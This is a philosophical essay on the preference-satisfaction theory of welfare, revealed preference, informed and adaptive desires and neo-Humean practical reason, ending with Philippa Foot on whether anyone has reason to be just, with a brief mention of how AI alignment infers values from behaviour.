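# Preference satisfaction, human goods and learning values from behaviour

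## What does it mean to equate a person's good with getting what they want?

The preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, or desire theory for short, is the view that a person's life goes well for them to the extent that they get what they want. It is a leading theory of well-being in philosophy, and many economists assume it without much argument. People often confuse it with two related ideas, one about what it is to choose well and one about what an observer can learn from someone's choices.

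An ordinary choice shows how they differ. Ruth, a nurse, can spend Friday evening at dinner with an old friend or work an overtime shift for extra pay. She goes to the dinner. A colleague might conclude that Ruth's week went better because she got the evening she wanted, which applies a theory of welfare. The colleague might instead conclude that Ruth chose sensibly because dinner served her wants better than the shift would have, and that choosing sensibly means nothing more than this. That conclusion applies a theory of practical reason, the capacity to work out what to do and how to live. Philosophers call the best-known modern form of this theory neo-Humean, after David Hume. Or the colleague might conclude only that Ruth wanted the dinner more than the money, because she picked the dinner. The colleague would then be using her choice to find out what she wants, without judging whether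 her week went better or whether she chose sensibly.

None of the three claims entails another. Suppose Ruth works the shift because she has misread her diary and thinks the friend is away. The theory of welfare may still be true, and she still wanted the dinner, but anyone who infers her wants from her choice will get them wrong. The economist John Harsanyi gives a medical example in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. Ron, who has pneumonia, asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment, when in fact A is.

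Suppose instead that Ruth works because the ward is short of staff and she cares about the patients. She may then be doing what she has most reason to do, even though it makes her own life a little worse. T. M. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, draws the same distinction using a man who abandons a valued ambition to help his family. The life he picks may be more worth choosing and still be a worse life for him. Ruth might also have promised to cover the shift. Someone can then agree that dinner would have been better for her but deny that her wants determine what she should do.

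An observer can also trust the method while rejecting the theory of welfare. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the early welfare economist A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He looked to desires only because he needed some link between those states and a measure in money.

Economists have often used a single preference ordering to describe a person's interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual behaviour. Amartya Sen objected to this in 1977, in a passage reprinted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). He wrote that someone with no use for the distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool".

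### Wants, preferences and goods

A desire, or want, is a favourable attitude towards one thing, while a preference compares two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, a judgement in favour of one thing over another. Some economists instead use the word for a disposition to choose one option over another, whatever goes on in the chooser's mind. The two readings differ on Harsanyi's example of a heavy smoker who decides, after much soul-searching, that he would rather stop and seeks medical help, but keeps smoking. He prefers to stop if a preference is a judgement, but to smoke if it is a disposition. Harsanyi counts the judgement as the real preference. "His stronger desire" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the one he feels more intensely, the one he acts on, or the one he would rather satisfy.

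A want is basic if the person wants the thing for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it as a means to something else. Ruth wants the overtime pay for what it will buy, but she may want her friend's company for its own sake. Desire theorists usually count only basic wants, and Heathwood gives a case that shows why. A woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is about to go skiing there. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good. On the standard version of the theory, a want is satisfied when the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied or ever learns of it.

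An intrinsic good is something worth having or doing for its own sake. Calling something an intrinsic good is a judgment about its worth, whereas a basic want is a fact about someone's psychology. Desire theorists think that only the satisfaction of Ruth's basic wants is good in itself for her. Their critics think that other reasons would make friendship, for example, good for her, and that she wants it for those reasons.

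### What a utility function records

Economists represent preferences with numbers. Suppose Ruth ranks dinner above overtime and overtime above an evening alone at home. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B, on either reading of "prefers". With a finite list of options, such a function exists whenever her ranking meets two conditions. It must be complete, meaning that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, meaning that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C.

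We can prove this by giving each option a number equal to how many options on the list it ranks at least as high as, counting itself. Dinner gets 3, overtime 2 and the evening alone 1. The numbers 50, 2 and −7 would work equally well, since only their order matters. For infinite sets of options the result needs a further condition, and in 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave an example of a complete and transitive ordering that no utility function represents.

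Both conditions are fairly demanding. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. A dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps until her money runs out. Completeness is harder to defend. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may be unable to say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

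A stronger theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, covers gambles. If a person's preferences among gambles meet some further conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, meaning the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. We can give dinner a utility of 1 and the evening alone a utility of 0. If Ruth is indifferent between the overtime shift for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of dinner and a 40 per cent chance of the evening alone, then overtime has utility 0.6. These numbers carry more information than the ranking alone. We can still change the zero and the unit by replacing each utility u with au + b, for any positive a and any b, but overtime will always lie three-fifths of the way from the evening alone to dinner.

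The philosopher John Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that the theorem doesn't support the conclusion that overtime would give Ruth three-fifths of the benefit dinner would. Suppose the goodness of someone's day were just the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy, and she could choose either one hour for sure or a coin toss between two hours and none. The expected number of hours is one either way. But if her utility is, say, the square root of the hours, the sure hour has utility 1 and the coin toss has an expected utility of about 0.71, so she takes the sure hour. Her preferences satisfy the axioms, but her utilities reflect her caution about risk as well as the amount of good at stake, so they don't measure the good alone.

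Kenneth Arrow had recognised by 1951 that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not measure a person's welfare. He pointed out that one could just as well square the utility scale and describe the person as maximising the expected value of the new scale's square root. The theorem gives a convenient way to state the laws of rational behaviour, but "it has nothing to do with welfare considerations". Harsanyi disagreed because he took these utilities to express how much importance people attach to their various needs and interests. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi, though he allows that Harsanyi's own work contains a much better argument. The mistake is easy to make because Jeremy Bentham used the word for a thing's tendency to produce benefit or happiness, as Broome (1991) recalls in *Utility*, and economists kept it while giving it a technical meaning that does not include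 benefit.

Saying that someone "maximises her utility" leaves open whether she acts for her own benefit. Suppose Ruth's friend falls ill on the Friday, and she ranks sitting up all night with him above all her other options. Any function that represents her ranking must give that option the highest number, so she maximises her utility by sitting up. She also loses the pay, the dinner and a night's sleep. If her own life goes worse for it, she has made a sacrifice. The high number doesn't show otherwise, because it only records where she ranked the option. According to a commentary titled *Rational fools*, Sen calls the error of thinking otherwise "definitional egoism", which means describing people as self-seeking merely because their choices are consistent. A desire theorist does have to explain how getting what one most wants can leave one worse off, but that is a difficulty for the theory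 of welfare, not for the mathematics.

### Why people have found the three claims attractive

On this theory of welfare, different things can be good for different people. Harsanyi mentions Sigmund Freud, who in his last and very painful illness refused strong painkillers because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. Most patients would take the drugs. On Harsanyi's view, each patient's own considered judgement decides what is best for him, which leaves little room for a doctor or an official who claims to know better. He called this principle preference autonomy and wrote that, in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

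The desire theory also draws support from Peter Railton's 1986 claim that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what they would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if they were rational and aware. Anything else, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". It is hard to believe that we can benefit people by giving them things that will never appeal to them. But this does not by itself establish the desire theory. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo reports wide agreement that Railton's remark is true in some sense, but very little agreement on which sense. He treats it as a constraint that hedonists, who identify the good with pleasure, should accept too. The desire theory's advantage over hedonism is that it can count things beyond a person's own experience as part of their good, such as having real friends,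 which people want and would not trade for a convincing illusion.

The theory of practical reason is appealing partly because it lets us call a choice irrational without first settling which ends are worth having, a question on which people rarely agree. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi described rational behaviour as the consistent pursuit of well-defined goals, selfish or unselfish, according to well-defined priorities. Some philosophers go on to derive the theory of welfare from the theory of practical reason. If a person has reason only to satisfy her desires, and she always has some reason to do what is in her own interest, then her interest must consist in the satisfaction of her desires. Heathwood sets out this argument, which shows how the two theories support each other, but the conclusion does not follow without the premise that she always has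 some reason to do what is in her own interest.

The method appears to make welfare measurable because, as Harsanyi notes, choices are public, whereas nobody can observe happiness directly. This attraction is hard to combine with the others. To deal with cases like Ron's, Harsanyi bases welfare on informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He concedes that these are theoretical constructs which nobody can directly observe. The more a theorist corrects people's wants to make them a plausible guide to their good, the less people's behaviour can establish what those corrected wants are.

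### From consumer theory to machine learning

Nineteenth-century economists generally meant pleasure when they spoke of utility. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to go further and define preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". His proposal led to the theory of revealed preference, in which an observer attributes preferences to a person based on their choices. In the theory's simplest form, a person reveals X to be at least as good as Y if she chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y. Older theorists had derived choice from preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory instead starts with choice and treats the preference ordering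 as only a formal representation of it.

Scholars dispute how radical Samuelson meant to be. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) examines the work of his student years and finds that from about the middle of 1938 he favoured an approach based on ordinal utility, so the familiar picture of a young behaviourist out to abolish utility is misleading. Most economists did not give up on mental states in any case, though some still defend the strict version.

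An observer can recover a person's ranking of options from their choices only if those choices are consistent, and a sensible person's choices may not be. Erna, a polite dinner guest, takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. She seems to have reversed her preference between the apple and nothing, but in both cases she wants to avoid taking the last piece of fruit, which a record that lists only "apple" and "nothing" leaves out.

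In papers of 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi brought preferences into ethics by asking how someone would choose between, for instance, capitalism and socialism if she had an equal chance of occupying any position in the resulting society. A rational chooser would maximise her expected utility, which in this case is the average of everyone's utilities, (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n. The result is a form of preference utilitarianism, the view that morality requires the greatest overall satisfaction of people's preferences. The average makes sense only if one person's utility is comparable with another's, and it matters morally only if utilities measure something of moral weight, so a good deal of Harsanyi's ethics depends on the point he and Arrow disagreed about.

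Computer scientists adopted the method of inferring preferences from behaviour. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify it in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour, and in the training of AI systems on people's comparisons between outputs. They also identify it in recommender systems, whose designers have often presumed that users find the items they are most likely to engage with the most rewarding. According to the paper, the method usually comes with three other claims: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means maximising their satisfaction, and that an AI system should act to satisfy them.

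Equating a person's good with getting what they want raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether wants are the right foundation for an account of what is good for people and what they have reason to do, or whether people want friendship and fairness because these are worth wanting. If wants do matter, the second question is whether a human or machine observer can learn from what people do which things they care about for their own sake.

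## Do our lives go better when our preferences are satisfied?

The simplest desire theory places no limit on what a person may want. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends it in the form of three claims. Every satisfied desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustrated desire is bad in itself for them. How good or bad it is depends only on how strong the desire is. The value of a life for the person living it, or of any part of that life, is the total:

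V = (sum of the strengths of satisfied desires) − (sum of the strengths of frustrated desires)

Suppose Ruth, the nurse who goes to dinner with her friend, wants his company with strength 8, a quiet table with strength 3 and a dry walk home with strength 1. If the restaurant is noisy but it doesn't rain, the evening is worth 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 to her. Nobody can measure desires this precisely, but the numbers help show what the theory implies.

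The theory's advantage over hedonism is clearest in a case that Lukas borrows from Thomas Nagel. A businessman believes that his family love him and his colleagues respect him. They are all pretending, so convincingly that he never finds out. His days are as pleasant as they would be if the love and respect were real. Most people still think that something has gone badly for him. A desire theorist can explain this, because the businessman wants real love and respect and has neither. But if events outside a person's experience can affect his welfare, it is hard to say which of them do.

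### Wants about distant things

Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger whose disease doctors believe is fatal. Out of sympathy, he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. The unrestricted theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He rejected the theory because he found this implausible. Scanlon's example is someone who wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition. Lukas's is a wish that the number of atoms in the universe be prime.

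Shelly Kagan argues against counting such wants. A benefit to a person must change the person, he says, and a person is just a body and a mind, so an event that changes neither cannot be a benefit. Lukas replies that welfare concerns how good a person's life is, and that a life has features the person lacks. A perfect physical duplicate of him, alone in an otherwise empty universe, would not teach philosophy or live in St. Louis. He thinks the character of a life also includes what the person wants and whether the world is that way. This shows how a remote event could be part of Parfit's life, but not that the event makes his life better.

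Lukas accepts that a stranger's recovery benefits someone who wished for it, and tries to explain why we think otherwise. He argues that each of us has an enormous number of wants over a lifetime, mostly about our own work, families and sensations. One wish about a stranger adds almost nothing to the total, so we mistake a negligible benefit for none. This is plausible if the wish is mild, as Lukas stipulates, but in Parfit's own version he strongly wants the stranger to recover. On Lukas's theory, someone who strongly wanted the number of atoms to be prime would benefit greatly if it were, and the size of the benefit can't explain why we doubt this.

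Most desire theorists would rather exclude the remote wants, but this is hard to do without excluding others that matter. Mark Overvold proposed counting only wants for things that can happen only while the person exists. The stranger can recover whether or not Parfit exists, so Parfit's want for the recovery doesn't count. But Heathwood points out that this rule also excludes a supporter's want that her team win, and some people hope for that as intently as they hope for anything. Parfit considered counting only wants about one's own life. Lukas answers that Parfit might have wanted to live in a world where the stranger recovers, which is formally about his own life but no more relevant to his welfare than the original want.

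Other theorists require the person to know that the want is satisfied. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, treats whether to require this as one of the most important choices for a desire theorist. A knowledge requirement answers the objections based on the stranger and the star. But it also implies that the businessman would be no better off with real love than with a perfect imitation, and avoiding that conclusion was one of the main reasons to prefer the desire theory to hedonism.

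### For whose sake, and with what kind of wanting

Barrett (2025) proposes a more promising restriction in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*. Philosophers usually describe a desire by saying who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds a fourth element, the person for whose sake one has it. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. Both desires have the same owner, the same object and perhaps the same strength, but she would have good reason to mind which one he had. Barrett writes this as D(A, x, s, t), meaning that agent A desires x with strength s for the sake of t. On his theory, x is good for A to the extent that A wants x for A's own sake and not merely as a means.

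Wanting something on one's own behalf is different from having a basic want for it. Ruth can have a basic want for her friend's recovery and want it entirely for his sake.

Parfit presumably wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so on Barrett's theory the recovery does not benefit Parfit. Someone who gives up a great deal to do her duty, because others need her to, can get what she most wants and still end up worse off. Parents and partners often want something both for the other person's sake and for their own, which would explain why a child's misfortune is also a misfortune for the parent. Barrett imagines a parent asking a reckless child to put on a helmet "for me".

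One objection is that the theory is circular. If wanting something for my own sake means wanting it because it is good for me, Barrett has explained a person's good by assuming it. He replies that we can want something for someone's sake without wanting it because it is good for them. A parent may want a dissolute grown-up son to become a decent person, for the son's sake, while admitting that the son would be worse off. Barrett therefore treats wanting something for someone's sake as a basic psychological fact that needs no further analysis. He grants that when we do this we generally think the thing good for the person in some very broad sense, so a critic may still suspect that the theory partly relies on a prior idea of the person's good.

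Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, instead distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from finding it genuinely attractive, and argues that only the second kind of wanting bears on welfare. For example, you and a good friend are down to the last slice of pizza, and you both secretly crave it. You say that you couldn't eat another thing and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening, but you wouldn't change your decision if you could. On the simple theory, you did what was most in your interest, since you got what you most wanted. Yet giving up the slice looks like a small sacrifice, because you were disposed to give it away but found eating it attractive.

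This distinction differs from the one between preference as a disposition to choose and preference as a judgement. You prefer that your friend have the slice in both of those senses, but you are not attracted to the outcome.

The same idea helps with compulsions. Parfit imagined being injected with a drug that causes no pleasure but leaves the user with an intense desire for another dose every morning, and having a free supply for life. If we add up satisfied desires, the addict's life goes very well. Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he sees no point in doing it. Neither man need find anything appealing in what he does. Heathwood also describes a smoker who has a wretched month resisting cigarettes, even though at every moment he gets what he most wants, which is not to smoke.

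Attraction needn't be selfish. In his earlier survey, Heathwood suggests that someone who enthusiastically embraces a moral ideal benefits when it is realised, while someone who obeys it grudgingly doesn't. But people can also be attracted to things that seem worthless. *The Elements of Well-Being* presents this as the main objection to desire theories, giving the examples of someone who wants a saucer of mud or wants to count the blades of grass along a street. Heathwood can exclude the person who counts grass compulsively and joylessly, but has no obvious way to exclude someone who loves it. He may not want to, since a desire theorist can say that counting grass is a good life for an unusual person.

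### Wants that change

Richard Brandt thought the fundamental difficulty for desire theories was that people's desires change. In Lukas's example, a man wants for years, with strength 10, to retire to Florida. By the time he retires, he has lost that desire and has a new one, with strength 1, to live elsewhere. If he moves to Florida anyway, the sum is 10 − 1 = 9, so the move makes his life better overall.

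Lukas accepts the arithmetic but thinks the example is unrealistic, because nobody has only two desires. The man presumably also wants a cooler climate, or to be near his family, or to keep away from alligators, and living in Florida would frustrate those desires every day. This makes the odd result rare but still possible, as in a case of Brandt's where a lifelong sceptic, who has always wanted no priest at his deathbed, asks for one when he is dying. Lukas thinks it would be cruel to refuse, but admits that if the old desire was strong enough, refusing would make the man's life as a whole better, even though it would make his last moments worse.

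The usual alternative is to count a desire only if the person still has it when the desired thing happens. That deals with Florida and the priest, but it excludes desires about the past. Lukas imagines having won a school ping-pong championship years ago and now suspecting that someone rigged it in his favour. He wants it to have been fair, and whether it was seems to matter to how well his life goes. Heathwood describes a man who has long wanted to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads the idea when the day comes. If he would spend years regretting not having jumped, perhaps he should force himself. Some philosophers distinguish desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. A person usually wants to skydive only if he will still want to at the time, but he may want his family to treat his remains in a certain way even though he will want nothing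 by then.

We can use these refinements to determine when a desire has lapsed, but not whether the person was right to give it up, which seems to matter too.

### Mistaken wants and informed desires

A person can also want something because he doesn't know enough about it. In Heathwood's example, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so counting only basic wants would still include this one.

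There are two ways to respond. The first is to keep the theory unchanged and distinguish what is good in itself from what is good overall. If the man's desire for the pie has strength 5, eating it is worth 5 in itself. But if it also frustrates later desires, not to feel ill and to go for a hike, with a combined strength of 20, the overall value is −15. Eating the pie is then a mistake, even though the pleasure of getting it was worth something in itself. Heathwood favours this reply because it doesn't depend on guessing what the man would want if he knew more.

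The more common response, Harsanyi's, is to count only the desires a person would have if he were fully informed. Henry Sidgwick had earlier found this form of the desire theory more promising, though he did not endorse it in the end, and his formula later inspired John Rawls's account of a person's good. But James Griffin observed that his fully informed self might love caviar, having acquired the taste, while his actual self would not benefit from being given it. Peter Railton and others therefore ask what a person's informed self would want *for his actual, uninformed self*. The informed self, however, might despise the uninformed one and wish him ill. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent makes the account circular, because it then defines a person's good as what someone who wanted his good would want for him.

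Scanlon has a more basic objection. Suppose he would strongly want to learn French if he fully appreciated how speaking it well would change his life. Then he probably has a reason to learn it, and learning it would probably be good for him. An informed-desire theorist can agree with this. But Scanlon argues that his reason comes from the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking French, not from the desire he would have if he were fully aware of them. That desire would be a response to the benefits, so mentioning it adds nothing once we have mentioned them. Informed desires may therefore match a person's good quite closely, but they do so because they respond to what is good about their objects, not because satisfying them makes those objects good.

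This rests on Scanlon's general claim that when someone decides what to do, she hardly ever treats her own desire as the reason, but considers what makes the thing desirable.

A desire theorist can reply by asking why enjoying speaking French is a benefit. If the answer is that people want enjoyment for its own sake, the benefit still depends on a desire. The desire theorist can also accept Scanlon's description of how people deliberate. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, uses Mark Schroeder's example of Ronnie, who likes dancing and has a reason to go to a party because there will be dancing there. Ronnie needn't think about his desire, but it may still explain why the dancing is a reason for him and not for someone who hates it. Similarly, Scanlon could think only about conversations in Paris, even if they would be good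 for him because he wants such things.

This reply works better for actual desires than for informed ones. Ronnie actually wants to dance, but Scanlon would have the desire in the French example only if he were differently informed, and it is much less clear how a desire that nobody has could make anything good for him. Informed-desire theorists may say that the desire indicates what suits his nature, but then his nature, rather than the desire, seems to explain the benefit. The argument is therefore strongest against the informed-desire version of the theory, which many defenders adopted to deal with mistakes. It leaves open whether enjoyment is good because we want it or we want it because it is good.

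### Wants adapted to deprivation

People who can't get what they want sometimes stop wanting it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are not worth having. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised this problem about people who have learned to want little after years of poverty or subordination.

The formula shows why this is awkward for a desire theorist. Suppose a woman wants an education with strength 8 and her family won't allow it, which gives −8. Over the years she stops wanting it and comes to want, with strength 3, the household routine she already has. Her total rises from −8 to +3, though her circumstances haven't improved. This result comes from the theory rather than the particular numbers, since Lukas says we advance our well-being by "getting what we actually want or wanting what we actually get".

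Part of the result is easy to accept. A dancer who can never dance again after an injury is really better off if she finds other things to care about. The woman probably also has wants besides her new ones. If she is often hungry, tired or afraid, her wants for food, rest and safety remain frustrated, whatever she now thinks about school. But suppose she is comfortable and content. An informed-desire theorist can say that she would still want an education if she knew what it was like. Scanlon's question about French then applies again, since her lack of understanding and independence seems to make her situation worse, and a wish she would have under other conditions adds little.

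A desire theorist can also say that a complaint about her situation need not be about her welfare. Her family may have wronged her even if she is now content. Scanlon makes a related point about Rawls's list of primary goods, such as income and liberties, and Sen's measure of what people are able to do and be. These are standards for deciding what a society owes its members, he says, and they give only a very incomplete picture of how well someone's life is going from her own point of view. Still, many people think the woman has also lost something for herself, and a theory based on her actual desires has trouble identifying the loss.

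### Success in rational aims

Scanlon thinks desire theories get some of their appeal from a better idea about aims. When we say that someone desires something, we often mean that it is one of her aims, and succeeding in one's aims seems to make a life better. He uses "aim" broadly, to include being a good son or living up to one's values. In the sense of "rational" he mainly uses, an aim is rational if the person has it and nothing about it gives her good reason to revise it or give it up.

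On this account, it matters both that the aim is worthwhile and that the person has adopted it. A woman who aims to learn French does better if she succeeds. Another woman who takes up the cello instead hasn't failed at anything, even if she would want to learn French if she thought hard about it. Nobody can pursue everything worth pursuing, so part of living well is choosing among worthwhile things.

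The account deals naturally with distant events. The composition of a star normally makes no difference to how well anyone's life goes, but it may for an astronomer who has spent decades on a theory that it would confirm. On this account, it also matters why someone changed his mind, which the desire theorist's rules about time left out. Scanlon imagines a man who devotes years to a political movement and then gives it up. Its later success makes his life better if the movement was worthwhile and he had merely lost hope, but not if he left because he rightly saw that it was worthless. If he has since joined an opposing group and both causes are worthwhile, we have to consider how much time and effort he gave to each and how much he contributed.

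Scanlon also doesn't have to add up every success. On a seaside holiday he may aim to show his child an unusual bird and to swim every day. These aims are rational, but it would be silly to measure his life by how many of them he achieves. Most small successes matter because they contribute to larger goals, such as a career, a friendship or being a good parent. The fact that an aim would be easy to satisfy is not usually a good reason to adopt it, so nobody can improve their life by collecting easy aims or by accepting Parfit's offer of the drug.

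Lukas doubts that having an aim makes the difference Scanlon and Griffin suppose. In his example, Parfit makes the stranger's recovery one of his central aims. He says some encouraging words to the stranger, leaves to enrol in medical school, and chokes to death. Years later the stranger remembers the words, takes his medicine and recovers. If the recovery did not benefit Parfit when he merely wished for it, Lukas sees no reason to think that it benefits him in this case. A defender of rational aims could reply that the recovery is now partly Parfit's doing, unlike in the original case, though a few kind words may be too slight an achievement to test the idea. The sports supporter is harder for this view to explain. She does not aim to win the match, so if her team's victory is good for her, it must be for some other reason, such as the pleasure she takes in it.

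Rational aims do not solve the problem of deprivation either. The woman who has given up on education may succeed in modest but worthwhile aims. Besides success in one's aims, Scanlon counts enjoyment as part of well-being, along with goods such as friendship and excellence in art or science. These goods depend on a person's caring about them, but they benefit her in other ways than by fulfilling her aims. Including them lets Scanlon say what the woman is missing. It also requires standards of worth that do not come from anyone's desires, so a desire theorist can't simply adopt his account as an improved version of their own.

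Scanlon doubts that any theory will determine how much weight to give each of these elements, and he doesn't think a person needs such a theory to run her own life. If asked why he works hard at philosophy, he would say that it is worthwhile or that he enjoys it. It would also be true that success will make his life better, but that wouldn't be the right kind of reason.

### Is the good thing what we want, or wanting it and getting it?

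Suppose Ruth wants her friend's company and gets it. A desire theorist can describe what is good for her in two ways, which Van Weelden calls the object view and the combination view. On the object view, the good thing is her friend's company, and it is good for her because she wants it. On the combination view, the good thing is the state of affairs in which she wants her friend's company and has it.

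The two views differ in more than wording, even though they can assign Ruth exactly the same level of welfare, because they explain her welfare differently. Van Weelden illustrates this with a deliberately silly theory, on which things are good for people only because the actor William Shatner wants them to have those things. If Shatner is benevolent and wants all of us to have just what we want, this theory gives everyone the same level of welfare as an ordinary desire theory. It is still absurd, because it gives the wrong explanation of why those things are good for us.

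Lukas holds the combination view, which is important to his defence of remote wants. The stranger's recovery by itself has nothing to do with Parfit. But the combination of Parfit's wanting the stranger to recover and the stranger's recovering is partly about Parfit, so it is less strange for that combination to be good for him. Lukas also thinks that a thing's intrinsic value must depend on its own intrinsic features, which rules out the recovery becoming good for Parfit merely because he wants it.

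Van Weelden replies that being good *for someone* is already a relation to that person, so the person's attitudes may well affect it. He also thinks that the combination view loses what drew many people to the desire theory, the belief that a person's good must appeal to her. Suppose Evangeline wants to meet William Shatner. On the combination view, the meeting itself isn't good for her. The good is the combination of wanting the meeting and having it, and she may not care about that combination at all. Her desire is part of the combination, but it doesn't make anything good. The view begins to look like a list of objective goods with a single item, satisfied desire, which benefits people whether or not they have any interest in it.

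The object view is closer to how friends think. When Ruth's friend recovers from an illness, she is glad that he is well, not that one of her desires now matches the world. On the object view, his recovery is itself good for her, whereas on the combination view his recovery and his company are good for her only as parts of a whole that includes her wanting them. But on both views, the value of the friendship to Ruth depends on her desires. If she stopped caring about him, his company would stop being good for her, and neither view allows for anything good for her about friendship that could explain why she should want it in the first place.

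### Preferences as evidence

Economists who advise governments often measure how much a policy would benefit people by asking what they would pay for it. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, because people sometimes prefer things for the sake of others, and false beliefs lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But they argue that welfare economists need only a weaker claim, that people's preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

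Suppose Ruth has worked both early and late shifts at a hospital for years, and would give up £15 a week to stay on the early ones. The hospital can fill either shift equally easily, so she has only herself to consider. She knows how each shift affects her sleep, her temper and her evenings. Her preference is good evidence that early shifts are better for her, and hedonists, desire theorists and those who believe in a list of objective goods can all accept this.

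Suppose she would also give up £15 a week to keep open a room where patients' relatives can sleep. She will never use it, and she wants it for their sake. This preference may be just as strong, but it isn't evidence of a £15 benefit to her. If an analyst recorded it as one and also counted what the relatives would pay for the room, he would count part of their benefit twice. Harsanyi's patient Ron, who asks for the wrong medicine, fails the other condition. He has only his own health in mind, but he is a poor judge of what will restore it.

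Sarch (2015) objects in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that this defence is incomplete, because someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable. This is easy to show for the shifts, since Ruth will be more rested and less irritable on any reasonable account of her good. It is much harder where the accounts disagree. Freud refused painkillers in his last illness so that he could think clearly, and he knew what he was choosing. A desire theorist will take his refusal as good evidence of what was best for him, while a hedonist may consider it a mistake. We cannot decide how far to trust his preference without deciding, at least in part, what his good consisted in.

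## If reason only serves wants, why should anyone be fair?

Theories of welfare concern a person's own good. A theory of practical reason also has to cover people's decisions about whether to benefit themselves at someone else's expense. Suppose Ruth's colleague Martin draws up the rota for their ward. The nurses have agreed to share the night shifts equally, but Martin can give himself fewer than his share without anyone noticing. He likes his sleep and doesn't care whether the rota is fair.

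Most people think Martin should keep to the agreement. On the neo-Humean view, whether he has any reason to depends on his wants. Quinn (1992), in *Rationality and the Human Good*, calls a theory neo-Humean if it takes the goal of practical reason to be satisfying a person's desires and preferences as fully as possible, after correcting them for misinformation, wishful thinking and the like. On such theories, one can't criticise a basic want as irrational in itself, though one can point out that a person's basic wants can't all be satisfied together. One can criticise an instrumental, or derived, want only for serving those basic wants badly.

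Martin's want to alter the rota is derived from his want for sleep. We could criticise it if he were likely to be found out, or if guilt would keep him awake, but he is safe and feels no guilt. Since he has no basic want to be fair, he makes no mistake in cheating. If cheating satisfies his wants best, it would even be irrational for him to be fair.

David Hume himself didn't hold this view. As Quinn notes, he denied that actions could be reasonable or unreasonable at all, except figuratively. Neo-Humeans think actions can be, and that a person's wants determine which actions are reasonable.

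### Villainy without inconsistency

The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot changed her mind twice about whether everyone has reason to be just. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she argued in 1959 that they do, because the virtues benefit whoever has them. She compared virtues to healthy limbs. Someone might occasionally benefit from a broken arm, but everyone has reason to want working arms, whatever they plan to do with them. We also depend on other people's trust and help for almost everything we want, so we all have reason to become just. This argument has difficulty with what she called the "tight corner", where being just does a person far more harm than good. In 1959 she replied that we should assess the general disposition to be just rather than single acts, but she later gave this difficulty as a reason for abandoning the argument.

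In her 1972 paper, *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, Foot drew the opposite conclusion. She began from Immanuel Kant's distinction between two kinds of "ought". A hypothetical imperative depends on what someone wants or what is in his interest. If we tell a traveller to take a certain train, and then learn that he isn't going home after all, we have to take the advice back. Moral judgements don't seem to work like this. We don't withdraw the claim that Martin should share the night shifts when we learn that he doesn't care about fairness. Kant concluded that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they bind people regardless of what they want.

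Foot replied that rules of etiquette also apply to people whatever they want. Etiquette requires someone invited in the third person to reply in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't take it back on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks. Yet these people may have no reason to obey, so a rule can apply to someone without giving him a reason to follow it. Foot could find no sound argument that moral rules were different. She concluded that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", since acting irrationally means defeating one's own purposes and a villain needn't do that.

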